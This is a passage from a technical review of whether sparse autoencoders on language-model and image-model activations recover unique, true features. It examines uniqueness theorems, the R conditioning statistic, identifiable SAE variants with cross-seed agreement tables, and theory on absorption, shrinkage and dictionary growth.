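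- **Matching the latents.** Richness provides two patches of the first SAE, with supports S₁ and S₂, that have only latent i in common. Suppose that their counterparts T₁ and T₂ had no latent in common. The aRIP would then keep those patches apart, although both pass close to dᵢ. If T₁ and T₂ had two latents in common, their patches would share a direction perpendicular to dᵢ, and that direction would have to lie close to both of the original patches, which meet only along dᵢ. So T₁ and T₂ share exactly one latent, which is the match for i.
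- **Matching the codes.** After the relabelling, both codes of an input have observed supports in the second SAE, so the aRIP limits how far apart they can be.

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also restricts its condition to unions of two supports, and only one of the two dictionaries must satisfy it. But the theorem's guarantee for the codes requires the full spark condition, whereas the aRIP is enough here because each SAE uses only its observed supports.

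The theorem also holds when training doesn't find the best solution. Its proof covers any two SAEs that meet the conditions, whereas the general definition in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* compares models that minimise the expected loss.

#### How demanding are richness and diversity?

A latent that is active on every input violates richness for the whole dictionary, because any two supports then share it. A latent that never fires also violates it, since it belongs to no support. In a hierarchy where a "poodle" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does, any two supports that contain "poodle" also share "dog", so the proof cannot isolate "poodle". If "poodle" fired without "dog" even rarely, the assumption would formally hold, since it requires only a positive probability.

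Nelson and colleagues' diversity condition originally required one batch of k varied codes per support. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they found that this was too weak. The k inputs must also share a support in the second SAE, which the original condition didn't guarantee. If the codes fill a region of positive volume, some support of the second SAE must cover enough of that region to supply a varied batch.

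The machine-checked part assumes a version of this last step, and the derivation from the diversity condition is proved only on paper. The Lean formalization also showed that the bounds hold without the disjoint supports in the richness condition.

Diversity fails when an SAE uses k latents for data with fewer than k degrees of freedom. Nelson and colleagues call such cases pathological. They are less clearly pathological in language models, because Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs use considerably more latents for a concept manifold than it has dimensions. Diversity fails even if the other active latents vary freely, because the latents on the manifold still cover only part of their own space.

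### What the statistic R can and cannot detect

To estimate how well a dictionary satisfies the aRIP, Nelson and colleagues use the eigenvalues λᵢ of the matrix G_S = D_SᵀD_S, which contains the inner products between the directions in S. The aRIP holds at level δ if all these eigenvalues lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Their statistic is the mean squared deviation from 1:

R(S) = (1/|S|)·Σ(λᵢ − 1)² = tr(G_S²)/|S| − 1

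With unit-length directions, R(S) equals |S| − 1 times the mean squared cosine between different directions in S. Random directions have a mean squared cosine of 1/N, so R averages (2k − 1)/N for a set of 2k of them, or about 0.103 when N = 768 and k = 40. A TopK SAE trained on Pythia-160M has an R of 0.183, which corresponds to a root-mean-square cosine of 0.048, compared with 0.036 for random directions. The directions it uses together are therefore somewhat more aligned than random ones.

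Calculating R for many pairs of inputs would take a lot of compute, so Nelson and colleagues choose S from a single input, using the 2k latents with the largest values before sparsification. They reason that the second k latents are the most likely to interfere with the first k. But those latents need not form an observed support, and other pairs of inputs could have worse combinations.

A more serious limitation is that R is an average, while the theorem depends on the eigenvalue furthest from 1. Suppose S contains 80 directions, of which two are identical and the rest are perpendicular to every other direction in S. The eigenvalues are 2, 0 and 78 ones, so R is 2/80 = 0.025, far below the value for random directions. Yet the set is linearly dependent and δ = 1. Random directions have a higher R, but their eigenvalues range from roughly 0.46 to 1.75, so a typical random set satisfies the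 inequality with δ of about 0.75.

A set of 80 can have an eigenvalue of zero, and so be linearly dependent, only if R is at least 1/79, or 0.013. The lowest R that Nelson and colleagues report for a language model is 0.114, which is too high to rule this out. Averaging over inputs also hides rare bad combinations. Their statement that learned dictionaries satisfy the aRIP therefore goes beyond the evidence from R, which does not even establish that δ is below 1.

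### Three changes to the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues first replaced the TopK function in a TopK SAE with AbsTopK, which allows negative activations and so removes the need for opposite pairs. They then added R to the loss with a weight of 0.1 and called the result an identifiable SAE, or iSAE.

The last change was a multistep encoder. Zhu and colleagues had shown that the usual encoder is the first step of an iterative method for sparse coding, with learned weights, and had left further steps to future work. The new encoder, called iSAE-ME, takes five steps:

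z⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK(Mz⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − b)), starting from z⁽⁰⁾ = 0

M is a learned matrix. If W = Dᵀ and M = I − DᵀD, each step takes the part of x that the current code does not reconstruct and adds its inner product with each latent's direction to that latent's activation. This lets the encoder correct for interference between latents, which a single step cannot do exactly.

All SAEs had 4,096 latents, 768 input dimensions and k = 40. To compare two runs, Nelson and colleagues matched the runs' latents one to one by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. Support overlap is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in either, so two codes with 40 active latents each, 20 of them shared, have an overlap of 20/60, or 0.33. Code difference is the distance between the matched codes divided by the average length of a code.

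They computed a second code for every input by running orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) on the learned dictionary, which they call an oracle. If OMP codes agree across runs while the SAE's codes do not, the encoder is causing the disagreement. However, OMP is guaranteed to find the best sparse code only under conditions that these dictionaries may not meet.

#### Synthetic data

The synthetic inputs were exact combinations of 40 out of 4,096 true directions, either independent random vectors or vectors grouped in clusters.

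| True directions | SAE | Squared error | R | Support overlap | Code difference | OMP overlap | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.882 | 0.172 | 0.606 |
| Independent | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.487 | 0.557 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
| Independent | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.487 | 0.558 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| Independent | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.997 | 0.020 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
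| Clustered | TopK | 0.357 | 0.120 | 0.149 | 0.840 | 0.250 | 0.633 |
| Clustered | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.393 | 0.637 | 0.675 | 0.804 |
| Clustered | iSAE | 0.319 | 0.095 | 0.497 | 0.526 | 0.706 | 0.843 |
| Clustered | iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.230 | 0.873 | 0.219 | 0.877 | 0.932 |

When the directions were independent, AbsTopK dictionaries were nearly the same across runs. OMP codes overlapped by 0.914, but the SAE's own codes overlapped by only 0.487, so most of the disagreement came from the one-step encoder. The multistep encoder removed almost all of it.

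The large gain from TopK to AbsTopK comes partly from the test's design. About half of the true activations were negative, so a TopK SAE would have needed 8,192 latents to represent both signs of every direction.

Regularisation contributed little to agreement. It had no effect when the directions were independent, since R was already at the random level. With clustered directions, iSAE-ME agreed best even though its R was the highest in the table, probably because the true directions are themselves close together, so an SAE that recovers them must have a high R. A low R therefore does not show that the dictionary is correct.

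#### Real activations

Nelson and colleagues repeated the comparison on layer 12 of Pythia-160M and on DINOv2, an image model.

| Model | SAE | Squared error | R | Support overlap | Code difference | OMP overlap | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
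| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.343 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.519 | 0.442 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.524 | 0.424 | 0.374 | 0.862 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.372 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.356 | 0.451 | 0.305 | 0.807 |

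On Pythia, two TopK runs shared about 23 of the 40 latents active on a typical input. AbsTopK raised the number of shared latents to about 31. Dictionary similarity increased much less, from 0.813 to 0.873, so comparing only the decoders would miss most of the improvement.

The regulariser lowered R on Pythia almost to the random level. OMP codes from different runs then agreed more, even though the dictionaries agreed slightly less. This is reasonable evidence that better conditioning makes sparse codes more stable. But the SAE's own codes agreed less on Pythia, falling to about 28 shared latents, and more on DINOv2. The tables give no spread between pairs of runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

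*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also supports a link between local geometry and agreement. It used six statistics from a single run to predict which latents would reappear under other seeds. A randomly chosen stable latent scored above an unstable one 87% of the time. In a further set of runs, crowding by neighbouring directions alone gave 81% to 86%. These predictions are about decoder directions, so they do not establish that the codes agree.

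AbsTopK reconstructed slightly worse than TopK on both models, contrary to what Zhu and colleagues found. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain the discrepancy. Greater agreement did not make the SAE more useful. On Pythia, AbsTopK scored below TopK at removing spurious correlations (0.330 against 0.381) and at changing one concept without disturbing others (0.031 against 0.043).

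### Does the theorem apply at these errors?

The ceiling on the reconstruction error is

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α/(8√k(α + 2)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

The diversity constant ζ is the smallest singular value of a k × k matrix whose columns are codes, so it cannot exceed the length of the longest code. The inputs in these experiments have length 1, which limits code lengths to about 1/√(1 − δ). In the most favourable case, δ = 0, α = 1 and ζ = 1, so the ceiling for k = 40 is 1/(24√40), or about 0.0066.

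The squared errors on Pythia correspond to typical errors of 0.38 to 0.42, around 60 times this ceiling. Even iSAE-ME on independent synthetic directions has an error of about 0.03, nearly five times the ceiling. The theorem also requires the error on every input to stay within the ceiling, but the measured values are averages.

Even if we ignore the ceiling, the bound on the distance between matched directions is too loose to be useful. At TopK's error on Pythia, it is at least 31, but two unit vectors are never more than √2 apart when the sign of one is chosen to minimize the distance.

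The ζ that Nelson and colleagues derive from the diversity condition is much smaller than 1. They allow the inputs with a given support in one SAE to be spread over all 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports of the other, then raise the resulting small volume to the 40th power. For this SAE, the guaranteed ζ is below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ even if the codes fill as much space as possible.

This number reflects the method of proof more than the behaviour of SAEs. Garfinkle and Hillar use a similar counting argument, and in their simulations with small families of supports, a small fraction of the required samples was usually enough. They also note that random noise in high dimensions may do much less damage than the worst-case noise their theorem allows. The near-perfect synthetic result also suggests that agreement extends well beyond the proven range. For language models, though, the theorem does not predict the measured overlaps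 or explain why one variant agrees more than another.

Training a standard SAE for longer would not necessarily bring it into range. Its one-step encoder has an amortisation gap that prevents exact recovery when F > N, and any encoder will have some error on activations that are not exactly 40-sparse.

### Why the best reconstruction agreed least

On both real models, iSAE-ME had the lowest reconstruction error, support overlap and dictionary similarity. Nelson and colleagues attribute this mainly to optimisation, since the synthetic results show that the architecture can produce consistent codes. They also acknowledge that the SAEs may be too small to represent the activations adequately.

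On Pythia, iSAE-ME shared slightly fewer latents across runs than TopK did, but its codes were closer together, with a difference of 0.297 compared with 0.492 for TopK. About 18 of the 40 latents in each iSAE-ME code had no active counterpart in the other run, and together they could have contributed at most about 4% of the code's squared length. This suggests that most of the strong latents matched across runs and the unmatched ones were mostly weak. On DINOv2, the code difference was about the same for both methods.

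If real activations have no exact 40-latent code, many choices of weak latents may reduce the error by similar amounts. A more flexible encoder can use more of these choices, and different runs can settle on different ones. On synthetic data, a more flexible encoder makes runs agree more because there is one exact code.

The OMP results fit this account. In all eight rows for real activations, OMP codes agreed less across runs than the SAE's own codes. If each input had a unique, well-determined sparse code, a method that searches for that code should agree across runs at least as well as a one-step encoder. The standard encoders probably agree more partly because they are simple, which leads different runs to similar compromises. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) makes the related point that encoders can lower the training loss through data-specific shortcuts without solving the sparse-coding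 problem.

Groups of latents that fire together may add to this freedom. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that directions within such a group can remain approximately free to mix, in addition to being reordered and rescaled. It gives the example of the recurring subspaces in which Gerasimov and colleagues found unstable latents. The richness condition excludes groups that always fire together, but at a realistic error, a group that nearly always does so is almost as poorly determined.

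To separate these explanations, one could freeze a single decoder and train several multistep encoders for it from different seeds. If the encoders' codes agreed, the disagreement in the table would come from the dictionaries. If the codes still differed while the errors stayed equal, the dictionary would allow several equally good codes for the inputs that occur.

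## When do autoencoder losses and training algorithms provably recover the true features?

The uniqueness theorems compare dictionaries that already give sparse and accurate codes. They do not establish that the true dictionary minimises an SAE's loss, or that gradient descent reaches it. Both can be false even when the data determine the dictionary.

### When features are active one at a time

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse an SAE that minimises reconstruction error alone, without a bias or an L1 penalty. Its encoder uses the decoder's own weights (the weights are *tied*):

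z = ReLU(Dᵀx), x̂ = Dz

They assume that each activation is an exact mixture x = Us. The columns of U are the n true feature directions u₁, …, uₙ, with n greater than N, and s lists the features' nonnegative strengths. Every feature is active with the same probability p, independently of the others. The SAE recovers the features if its code z equals s, apart from the order of the latents and any extra zeros.

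Their main positive result concerns the limit as p approaches zero, where nearly every nonzero activation comes from a single feature. Suppose D = U and only feature i is active, with strength a. Latent j then computes a·⟨uⱼ, uᵢ⟩ before the ReLU. If no two features have a positive cosine, every latent except i outputs zero, latent i outputs a, and the reconstruction is exact. Inputs with two or more active features are too rare to affect the loss, so the true dictionary is optimal.

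The condition on the cosines is strict. Dorrell points out that at most 2N directions can satisfy it, which is 1,536 for the activations of Pythia-160M. Even five features arranged in a pentagon in a plane violate it, because neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31.

The limit also applies only when features are so rare that the average number active at once, np, is far below 1. In Miller and colleagues' SAE for Gemma 2 2B, an average latent fires on only 0.03% of inputs, but 20 of the 65,536 latents are active at a time. If the network itself had as many features, each this rare and firing independently, only about one activation in 23 million would contain fewer than two of them.

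#### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong directions

Cui and colleagues also state that the true dictionary is the only optimum in this limit when the SAE has exactly n latents. Their proof works through only two perpendicular features in two dimensions, and the statement fails for some dictionaries that contain opposite pairs of features. One counterexample has four features in a plane, pointing along the positive and negative halves of two perpendicular axes. None of their pairwise cosines is positive, so the conditions hold. An SAE whose four latents point along the same axes rotated by 45° still reconstructs every activation exactly, because each opposite pair of latents reproduces the coordinate along its axis. But a single active feature of strength 1 now makes two latents fire, each at 0.71.

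The same construction works in N dimensions for any data. A ReLU SAE with at least 2N latents can reach zero reconstruction error by using N opposite pairs along arbitrary perpendicular axes, without learning anything about the features. A sparsity constraint rules this out. In the example, rotating the latents raises an L1 penalty from 1 to 1.41, and with a limit of k = 1, only the true dictionary reconstructs the data exactly, by the same argument as in the simplest case of the Hillar–Sommer theorem.

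*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to separate encoder and decoder weights. It also covers transcoders, which predict a later layer's activations, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers or models at once. Tang and colleagues prove that, as features become rare, the leading part of the loss is zero if and only if the model perfectly reconstructs each feature when it is active alone. The rotated latents also meet this condition, so it does not guarantee recovery, although the paper describes global minima as correct recovery. Tang and colleagues also treat the one-feature approximation as effectively exact for real networks because each feature is rarely active, but this reasoning ignores how many features there are.

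To allow small positive cosines, they bound every cosine by ε in absolute value and show that the true dictionary has a loss proportional to ε². But the constant of proportionality includes a factor of n, and the Welch bound keeps nε² above n/N − 1. With 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, one active feature of strength 1 also makes about half of the other latents fire. Together, these latents produce a squared error of roughly 10, whereas an SAE that outputs zero has an error of 1. A tied ReLU encoder therefore needs something else to suppress interference, such as a bias or a limit on k.

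### Why features shrink when they are active together

Suppose two features have opposite directions, u and −u, and strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation is 0.2u. An SAE with the true dictionary returns the code (0.2, 0) and reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the first feature has lost 80% of its strength and the second has disappeared. Cui and colleagues call these effects feature shrinking and feature vanishing. In their example, a third feature with strength 0.5 is perpendicular to both, so the SAE's strongest latent represents the weakest of the three features.

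No encoder could recover the strengths here, because (1.0, 0.8) and (0.2, 0) produce the same activation. The network has already discarded the information.

Shrinkage can also occur when the activation determines the feature strengths. Suppose two features, each with strength 1, point in directions 120° apart, so their cosine is −1/2. The directions are linearly independent, so only one code is possible. Yet a tied encoder computes 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for each latent, and the reconstruction has half the correct length. Separate encoder weights solve the problem for these two features, but not for a dictionary with more latents than dimensions.

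An L1 penalty causes further shrinkage, even if a separate optimisation finds the best code for each input. Suppose that two latents have the correct directions, with cosine c, and that both are active. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to z₁ to zero gives

(s₁ − z₁) + c(s₂ − z₂) = λ/2

and the equation for z₂ is the same with the indices swapped. Each activation is therefore too small by λ/(2(1 + c)). For perpendicular directions this is the familiar λ/2. At a cosine of −1/2 it doubles to λ, and at 1/2 it falls to λ/3. The amount that a feature loses thus depends on which other features are active.

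Cui and colleagues conclude more broadly that SAEs cannot fully recover features unless those features are extremely sparse. Their argument rests on a theorem that if the features form opposite pairs or polygons, the true dictionary remains optimal at any sparsity, so even an optimal SAE shrinks them. The theorem is correct for perpendicular opposite pairs, because the reconstruction is exact. It fails for three features spaced 120° apart if the SAE has a fourth latent. Four latents arranged as two perpendicular opposite pairs then reconstruct every input exactly, while the true directions leave an error whenever two features are active together. The proof shows only that the reconstruction errors average to zero, which does not guarantee that the loss is minimal. O'Neill and colleagues' result on one-step encoders better supports the same pessimism about recovery.

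In a synthetic test, Cui and colleagues trained a small network to store features in 20 dimensions, then trained an SAE with 200 latents on its activations. As the features became rarer, fewer of them activated the same latent. This fits the claim that sparsity helps, and suggests that the benefit extends beyond the cases the theorem covers, since some pairs among 200 directions in 20 dimensions must have positive cosines.

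#### Reweighting the reconstruction error

Shrinkage can occur without increasing the loss, because the loss measures errors in the activation, not in the code. If the SAE has the true dictionary U and its code is wrong by r = s − z, the squared reconstruction error is ‖Ur‖². In the example of opposite features, r = (0.8, 0.8) and Ur = 0, so the reconstruction error is zero.

Cui and colleagues propose giving each dimension of the activation its own weight, with less weight on dimensions where many features interfere. The loss becomes ‖Γ(x − x̂)‖², where Γ is a diagonal matrix. The aim is to bring UᵀΓ²U closer to the identity matrix, because if the two were equal, the loss would equal the squared error in the code. They cannot be equal, because UᵀΓ²U has rank at most N and the n × n identity has rank n. The weights also cannot help with the opposite features, since Ur = 0 implies ΓUr = 0.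 But when some reconstruction error is unavoidable, the weights do change which errors training reduces first.

The experiments are more encouraging than this algebra. On synthetic data with frequently active features, the weighted SAE recovered the true strengths more accurately than the ordinary one, with a similar reconstruction error. On Pythia-160M, Cui and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 and based the weights on variance. Averaged across the 12 layers, a language model's explanations became 3.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting when the latents fired, with gains between 0.8 and 6.9 points. This is good evidence that the latents became easier to describe, but weak evidence of recovery, because Gerasimov and colleagues obtained predictive explanations even for latents from a randomly initialised network.

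### How training can get stuck

Even if the true dictionary is the global minimum of a loss, gradient descent can get stuck in other minima. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with two features and two latents when k = 1. If latent 1 has the higher value before the TopK step for both features, it fires for both, so latent 2 never fires and receives no gradient. A small change to the weights does not change which latent TopK selects.

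As a numerical example, suppose the two features are equally important and have a cosine of 1/2. The best direction for latent 1 is halfway between them, 30° from each, which leaves a squared error of 25% of each feature's squared length. Assigning one latent to each feature would reduce the error to zero, but to get there gradient descent would have to pass through a point where the winning latent changes. Resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used to revive dead latents, can escape this solution by giving latent 2 new weights that make it the winning latent for one of the features.

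Tang and colleagues call this feature absorption, which they define as one latent firing for two or more features. The term more often refers to a different failure, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one in some cases, so "merging" describes their example better.

They also state a general theorem that every grouping of features an encoder can produce has a corresponding local minimum. The theorem needs a further condition, because a latent that merges two features is not always stable. Suppose the two features are perpendicular and one is more important because it is more frequent or stronger. Latent 1 then achieves the lowest error by representing the more important one exactly and ignoring the other, so training its encoder and decoder together moves it away from the mixture. The less important feature may still go unrepresented.

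Such minima could explain some of the disagreement between seeds, if different initialisations merge different features. Tang and colleagues do not prove how often training ends in one, or that training converges to the true dictionary.

### Controlling how often each latent fires

A guarantee about training has to account for how the weights change from their random starting point. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove what they believe is the first such guarantee for an SAE. They model each activation as a nonnegative combination of at most s of n features, where n can exceed the number of dimensions. The same activations can sometimes be factorised this way with different sets of features, so they also define when the features are identifiable.

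Their SAE has tied weights, but each latent has its own bias and output scale. The training algorithm, *bias adaptation*, adjusts the biases directly to keep the activations sparse while preventing latents from dying. Lowering a latent's bias makes it fire less often, and raising the bias can revive a latent that has stopped firing.

A rough calculation shows why this helps. Suppose 40 of 4,096 features are active, each with strength 1, and their directions are random in 768 dimensions. If the SAE has the correct directions, interference shifts each latent's value by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.23. About 2,000 of the inactive latents fire without a bias. A bias of −0.7 reduces this to about four, but also puts about four of the 40 active features below the threshold. Each latent then fires on roughly 1% of inputs, which is also how often its feature is active. An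 algorithm that controls the firing rate can therefore find a reasonable threshold without knowing the true directions. The correct latents output about 0.3 instead of 1, but the output scale can compensate for most of this.

Under certain conditions, the algorithm provably recovers every feature when the data come from the assumed statistical model. The proof relies on the SAE being wide enough to ensure a good initialisation and on the latents' inputs being approximately Gaussian. It covers a simplified version of the algorithm, while the experiments use an improved variant called Group Bias Adaptation. The theorem shows that gradient-based training can recover features in superposition, but not that it does so in a language model.

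Chen and colleagues tested the improved variant on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They report that it matched the best available trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error and learned more consistent features across runs than the methods they compared it with. In their assessment, TopK achieves only the trade-off and L1 training only the consistency. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern on GPT-2, although Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than L1. If the result holds up, a training method can make features reproducible without worsening reconstruction, though reproducible features can still be wrong.

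### Conditions that every optimum must meet

All of these results assume that true sparse features generated the data. Dorrell instead asks what an optimal dictionary must look like for any data. He analyzes the L1 loss with a learned bias and uses the optimal code for each input, so the result is not limited by what an encoder can compute.

The case of two latents needs only a small change to the dictionary. Let their directions d₁ and d₂ have cosine c. For any small positive t,

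z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = (z₁ − t·z₂)d₁ + z₂(d₂ + t·d₁)

This moves part of latent 1's work into latent 2 without changing the reconstruction, and it affects the average L1 penalty in three ways:

- Latent 1's average activation falls by t·mean(z₂).
- Restoring d₂ + t·d₁ to unit length raises latent 2's average activation by about tc·mean(z₂).
- Where latent 1 was off, its activation would become negative. Adding a constant to it on every input prevents this, and the bias can cancel the effect on the reconstruction. The constant has to be t times the largest value that z₂ takes while latent 1 is off.

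If these changes add up to a decrease, the original dictionary was not optimal. Repeating the argument with a negative t gives a second inequality, and together they require

min(z₂ | z₁ = 0) ≤ (1 − c)·mean(z₂) ≤ max(z₂ | z₁ = 0)

The minimum and maximum run over inputs on which latent 1 is off. The same must hold with the two latents swapped.

Independent sparse latents easily satisfy both inequalities. While latent 1 is off, latent 2 is sometimes zero, which satisfies the left-hand inequality. In most cases, latent 2 also sometimes reaches at least twice its mean, which satisfies the right-hand inequality for every possible cosine.

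#### Absorption

Suppose that latent 1 represents dogs and latent 2 represents labradors. Every labrador is a dog, so z₂ is always zero when z₁ is zero. The right-hand inequality becomes (1 − c)·mean(z₂) ≤ 0, which can hold only if c = 1, meaning that the two latents have the same direction. So an optimal L1 dictionary cannot contain both a complete "dog" latent and a separate "labrador" latent.

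Suppose dogs occur on 10% of inputs and labradors on 2%, and the two features have perpendicular directions and strengths of 1. If latent 1 represents dogs and latent 2 represents labradors, the average L1 penalty is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12, in units of λ. Fully adding the dog direction to latent 2 gives it the direction (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and an activation of √2, while latent 1 now fires only for other dogs. The average penalty falls to 0.08 + 0.02·√2, or about 0.108. It decreases along the whole path between the two solutions, so gradient descent can follow it.

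The result is absorption in the usual sense, where the "dog" latent has the correct direction but stays off for labradors. Leaving out the labrador latent causes the opposite error, where the "dog" latent fires on every dog but has the wrong direction. Dorrell shows that an optimal "dog" latent must then include part of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Since a fifth of the dogs are labradors, the direction that minimises squared error is proportional to d₁ + 0.2·d₂.

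Both solutions occur even though the original directions are linearly independent, so the spark condition does not prevent them.

#### Splitting

If the dictionary is large enough to have a latent for every breed, the general "dog" latent may have no inputs left to represent. Dorrell interprets absorption as a form of this splitting in which the general latent comes to represent everything the specific latents miss.

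Mutually exclusive categories are much more stable than a hierarchy. If the categories' directions are perpendicular and some inputs belong to none of them, one latent per category satisfies the full condition. If no more than half of all inputs belong to any category, the condition holds for every arrangement of the directions.

Splitting can continue past natural categories. As with the "blue square" latent, a single latent pointing along the sum of two contributions has a lower L1 penalty than two separate latents. With unlimited latents, the L1 loss is therefore lowest when each input activates at most one latent, and inputs share a latent only if they lie in the same direction from the bias. Dorrell also shows that once the reconstruction error on every input has length at most λ/2, no additional latent can lower the loss. The splitting observed in wider SAEs is thus expected under this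 loss, and does not by itself show that the network lacks general features.

#### Tests on GPT-2

Dorrell checked these conditions on an L1-trained SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of 65,024 tokens, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated the two-latent condition. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from layer 4, 146 pairs violated it. French and German text also produced violations. On French Wikipedia, a latent for foreign words in English text fired so widely that it was active on every token where some grammatical latents fired. So the condition can fail in practice, but the SAE satisfies it on the kind of data it was trained on.

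Another prediction, about shrinkage, is that the error along an active latent's direction should average λ/2 at an optimum. Dorrell estimated λ/2 as 2.32 from the training settings, and the median across latents was 2.38. This close agreement suggests that the SAE is near an optimum of its own loss in this respect, despite its one-step encoder.

Passing the pairwise test is only weak evidence that absorption would not lower the loss for a pair of latents. The upper limit depends on a maximum, so a single input with an active labrador latent and an inactive dog latent can be enough to pass. Suppose 1% of labrador inputs lack the dog feature, which satisfies the pairwise condition, and that λ = 0.1 and the bias is zero. With the best code for each input, the average loss on labrador inputs is still lower after full absorption (0.14) than with the original pair of directions (0.19). Absorbed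 latents also pass the test, because they no longer fire together.

The table compares the assumptions behind these theories with what is known about real activations.

| Assumption | Theory that uses it | Checked on real activations? |
|---|---|---|
| At most one feature is active on nearly every input | Cui and colleagues; Tang and colleagues | Only indirectly; SAEs typically have 20 to 250 active latents |
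| No two features have a positive cosine | Cui and colleagues | No; impossible for more than 2N features |
| Features are independent and equally frequent | Cui and colleagues | Not directly; latents differ widely in frequency, and hierarchies would violate independence |
| Activations are exact sparse, nonnegative mixtures | Cui and colleagues; Tang and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | Not established; trained SAEs leave a substantial error |
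| The dictionary and codes are a local optimum of the L1 loss | Dorrell | Partly; one GPT-2 SAE passed tests of several necessary conditions |

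## Do the same features persist when the dictionary grows or the data change?

A comparison of seeds holds the number of latents F, the limit k and the training data fixed. Most of the uniqueness theorems also compare dictionaries with the same F and k. But the experimenter chooses F and k, and nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active at once. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), an SAE with too few latents has to leave some concepts out or give several to one latent, while an SAE with too many ends up with latents that never fire or with several latents for one concept.

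The training text, which is also chosen by the researcher, determines how often each feature is active but not which features the network has. If a network has a canonical set of features, SAEs with more latents or different training text should find many of the same ones. A dictionary can pass every seed test and still fail this test, as the nine coloured-shape combinations would if the SAE were retrained with F = 6 and k = 2.

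### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues start from two earlier observations. In one, an example of feature splitting, a small SAE had one latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), and a larger SAE had three in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In the other, a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller SAE did not represent at all.

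To tell the two cases apart, they developed *SAE stitching*, which inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE had missed, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent repeats information that the smaller SAE already represents, and they call it a reconstruction latent. A reconstruction latent should replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE, not be added alongside them.

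They applied this to eight L1-trained SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs. Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so they classified latents by decoder direction. They counted a latent as novel if its highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma 2. They chose both thresholds after exploring which latents lowered the error.

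In the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. Adding them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 on other inputs. The other 879 latents each had a close counterpart among the smaller SAE's 768, so some of those 768 must match more than one, as they would if features had split. Between two SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart, so changing the size mattered much more here than retraining.

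Swapping groups of related latents almost always reduced the number of active latents. Some latents in the larger SAE were close to several in the smaller one, which suggests that they combine those smaller-SAE latents. The threshold allows for this because an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a latent for "blue square" would count as close to both "blue" and "square".

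The novel latents are good evidence that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, which is unsurprising for an SAE with no more latents than dimensions. They are weaker evidence about what the network represents, because a latent lowers the error whenever it captures part of what the smaller SAE failed to reconstruct. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives an example where splitting looks like an artefact. In a task where GPT-2 small must work out who receives an object, a name can appear in one of two positions. An SAE spread this distinction over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning.

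Whether features keep splitting as a dictionary grows seems to depend on the sparsity penalty. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on a toy network whose tasks limited the number of meaningful features. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising at every size. This fits Dorrell's result that a new latent can lower the L1 loss only while the reconstruction error is large relative to the penalty.

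### Latents that decompose into other latents

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used an average of four to reconstruct each direction.

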